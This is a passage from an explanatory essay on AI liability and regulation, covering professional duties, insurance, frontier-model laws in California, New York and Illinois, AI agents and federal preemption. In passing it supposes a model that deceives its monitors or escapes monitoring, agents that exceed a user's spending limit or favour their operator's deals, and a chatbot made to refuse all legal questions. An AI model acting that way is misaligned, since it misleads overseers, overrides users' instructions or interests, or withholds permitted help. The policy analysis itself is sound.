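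Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. They warn that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early. For example, some laws identify risky models by the computing power used to train them, but developers can now also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers.

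According to the same report, it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal with harm from general-purpose AI. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across developers, companies that build applications, deployers and users. The growing use of AI agents adds to the uncertainty.

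These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Taskforce considered whether English courts could decide a claim, while the Safety Report considers whether liability protects people and gives companies reason to take care. The Taskforce also accepts that some victims will get nothing. In its view, quoted by the law firm Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if no one is at fault and the harm is outside the narrow scope of product liability. Stevens & Bolton note that the Taskforce's Legal Statement leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI.

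Flexible legal standards adapt only when courts decide cases, and in Utah and Colorado 97 percent of patients injured by negligence never sued. Waiting for the courts therefore makes sense for a dispute between a hospital and its software vendor, which can both afford lawyers, but less sense for harm that victims will never notice.

### Advice with no licensed person behind it

A woman might lose a good legal claim because a general chatbot gave her advice that no competent lawyer would give. Even if a court held that the developer owed her a duty, as the notary owed one over the will, it might compare the developer with other developers rather than with lawyers. Legislators who want such advice to meet a professional standard will probably have to say so in a statute.

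The easiest new rule to adopt would forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. Pennsylvania is already using an old medical licensing law to do this, so a new ban would mainly make enforcement easier, especially if it let users sue. It would do little to improve the quality of advice, because a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a doctor can still recommend the wrong dose.

Registration would do more. Investment advisers must register because of what they do, whether a person or an algorithm chooses the portfolio. A state could also register companies whose systems draft court papers for a particular user's case, and require them to test the system, keep records and meet a lawyer's standard of care. Part of the cost would fall on people like Joe, the passenger with the $50 refund claim, if the price of his tool rose from $10 to $60. The state could limit that cost by exempting small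 claims in which a bad letter can't cost the user much more than the claim is worth.

A general chatbot is harder to fit into this scheme because people use the same product for legal motions, diet plans and wedding speeches. Its developer might make it refuse all legal questions rather than register, which would leave some users with no source of legal help. In the United States, a rule about the content of advice could also face a free-speech challenge after *Chiles*. A ban on false claims to hold a license is less vulnerable to that challenge.

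### Harm to people who are nobody's client

Negligence law often protects strangers from physical injury, but much less from purely financial loss or from people who misuse a product. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for a stabbing. A developer would be liable for misuse if its AI was "obviously dangerous", or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. According to Freshfields, the more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

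This leaves developers with too little reason to protect outsiders. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people whose likeness appears in sexual images made without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

A general duty to prevent financial loss to everyone a model affects would be too broad, because one error could produce claims from millions of strangers. Legislators can instead give people specific rights in particular kinds of decisions, as lending law does for rejected applicants. Colorado will do this from January 1, 2027, for automated decisions in employment, lending, insurance, health care, education and some other fields. Under the law, as summarized in Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026), companies must tell people when they use an automated system in one of these decisions, and must explain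 what role it played within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's law will give a rejected job applicant rights that professional duty never gave her, but she can't sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and through 2029 companies get a chance to fix a violation before they face a penalty, so Colorado may have trouble enforcing the new duty.

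### Losses too small to sue over or too large to pay

Schwab's duty was clear enough for the SEC to collect $187 million. The client who lost about $250 a year needed a practical way to enforce that duty herself, rather than a new duty. Fixed damages would make it practical for her to sue. California, for example, sets damages of $5,000 for each unlawful recording, but at that rate a busy clinic could owe millions for recordings that caused its patients no loss. A smaller fixed sum with an overall cap would reduce this risk. Alternatively, a regulator could order refunds for every affected client, if it has the staff and the data to find them.

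Very large losses need a different remedy, because a clear duty is worth little against a bankrupt company. Take the company with $1 billion in assets and a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. If the law made it insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be at least $100 million a year:

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

Halving the chance would then save the company $50 million a year instead of $5 million, provided the insurer could verify the improvement.

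Such a premium would put many start-ups out of business. That is the right result if their products aren't worth the risk, but insurers have so little loss data that they might overcharge safe companies too. Trout also estimates that the commercial market could cover only about $20 billion for one company. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared pool, but the law caps what they owe. A cap makes the risk insurable, though it leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it.

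For smaller risks, compulsory insurance is easier to justify. A rule could require clinics to carry insurance that does not exclude AI, so that patients do not lose compensation because of a clause they never saw.

### Risks that only the developer can see

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model sometimes deceives the people monitoring it. Nobody has been harmed, so nobody has a negligence claim, and a hospital that uses the model can't find out about the result. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose and how a model performed in internal tests, and often disclose little of it. Developers also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, and a deployer's duty of care doesn't cover these systems because they have no deployer.

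California, New York and Illinois have created duties for this situation. Each law applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's law does not cover companies that only use models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

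| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Can an injured person sue under it? | No | No | No |

Professional duties contain nothing comparable to the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also treats a model's deception of its developer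 to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, when it happens outside a test and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

But the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. In California and Illinois, it means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If a chatbot's bad advice about medication killed 200 people in separate conversations, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe under these laws.

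These state laws don't compensate anyone either. New York and Illinois give injured people no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. In California only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones but cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fines alone are a weak incentive, and the publicity may matter more.

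The laws could still help a victim who sues under ordinary negligence law. If a developer published a framework and ignored it, her lawyer could use the framework as evidence of what the company considered careful. The incident reports will help her less, because California and Illinois exempt them from public-records requests. A hospital that uses the same model can't read them either. A new rule could require developers to warn affected customers about serious faults, much as makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration. But companies might then record less, for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

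Illinois's audits should make developers' frameworks more credible. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means following a framework the developer wrote, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

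The other problem is a shortage of qualified auditors. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but the Assembly put them off until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was "nascent". The final law dropped the requirement. Illinois has given auditors until 2028.

### AI agents that act before anyone reviews them

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a woman who tells her human assistant to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery. If the assistant spends $150, the assistant has exceeded the authority given and owes the extra $50. An AI agent can't owe money, so a court would have to divide the loss among the user, the company that runs the agent and the delivery firm. The law on this is unsettled, and test cases may resolve it.

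Riedl and Desai also describe an agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this secretly would breach the duty of loyalty. A shopping platform may owe its users no such duty, so this is a missing duty rather than an unsettled one. Users may also never learn of the lower price. A narrow rule could require the platform to refuse such deals or disclose them before the purchase.

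A court ruling after the harm is a poor remedy when an agent's action is hard to undo. If an agent cancels a patient's follow-up scan and a tumor is found late, damages can't restore the lost treatment time. A new rule could require a person to confirm payments above a set amount, the sale of a home or a change to medical treatment before the agent acts. It could also make the deployer pay when its agent exceeds the user's stated limit. Confirmation would slow the agent, and people who get too many prompts would learn to click without reading, so the rule should require it only for a few serious steps.

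### Banks and safe harbors

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, but a customer with perfect evidence that a bank's language model had unlawfully refused her a loan would still win her case. The only unsettled question is which controls examiners will accept, and guidance can settle that without a new duty.

Regulators could go further and offer a safe harbor, which protects a firm from penalties if it follows a named standard. This would reward a bank for testing its system before use, restricting what its agents can do and measuring error rates. But the bank might do no more than the standard requires. Two Sigma might have met a written standard while leaving a known weakness unrepaired. The protection should therefore end once a firm knows of a serious fault and does not fix it. It should also expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews it, and should not stop injured customers from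 claiming compensation.

Under California's frontier law, the state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then satisfies California law by doing so, and violates California law if it fails. This is a useful model because it avoids duplicate work without letting the developer escape both sets of rules.

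### Whether Washington will override the states

These state rules may not last. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order can't displace a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorized can do that.

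The pressure has still had some effect. Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced that law with the notice-based one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state law.

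Congress does have that authority but hasn't used it. A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove that part (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

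The sponsors did narrow it in their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official (Capitol Releases). It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in those areas. The bill would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for deployers, so a doctor's duty of care and a state's consumer protection law should survive. That protection could shrink if courts read "developer" broadly enough to include, for example, a hospital that retrains a model on its own scans.

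As of late November 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws, and Democrats will control the House from January. On November 19, one of the bill's sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way. This rule would be easy to apply to a single deadline. If the federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would give way. The rule would be harder to apply to a state law with stricter audits but slower reporting, because someone would have to decide whether that law was more protective overall.
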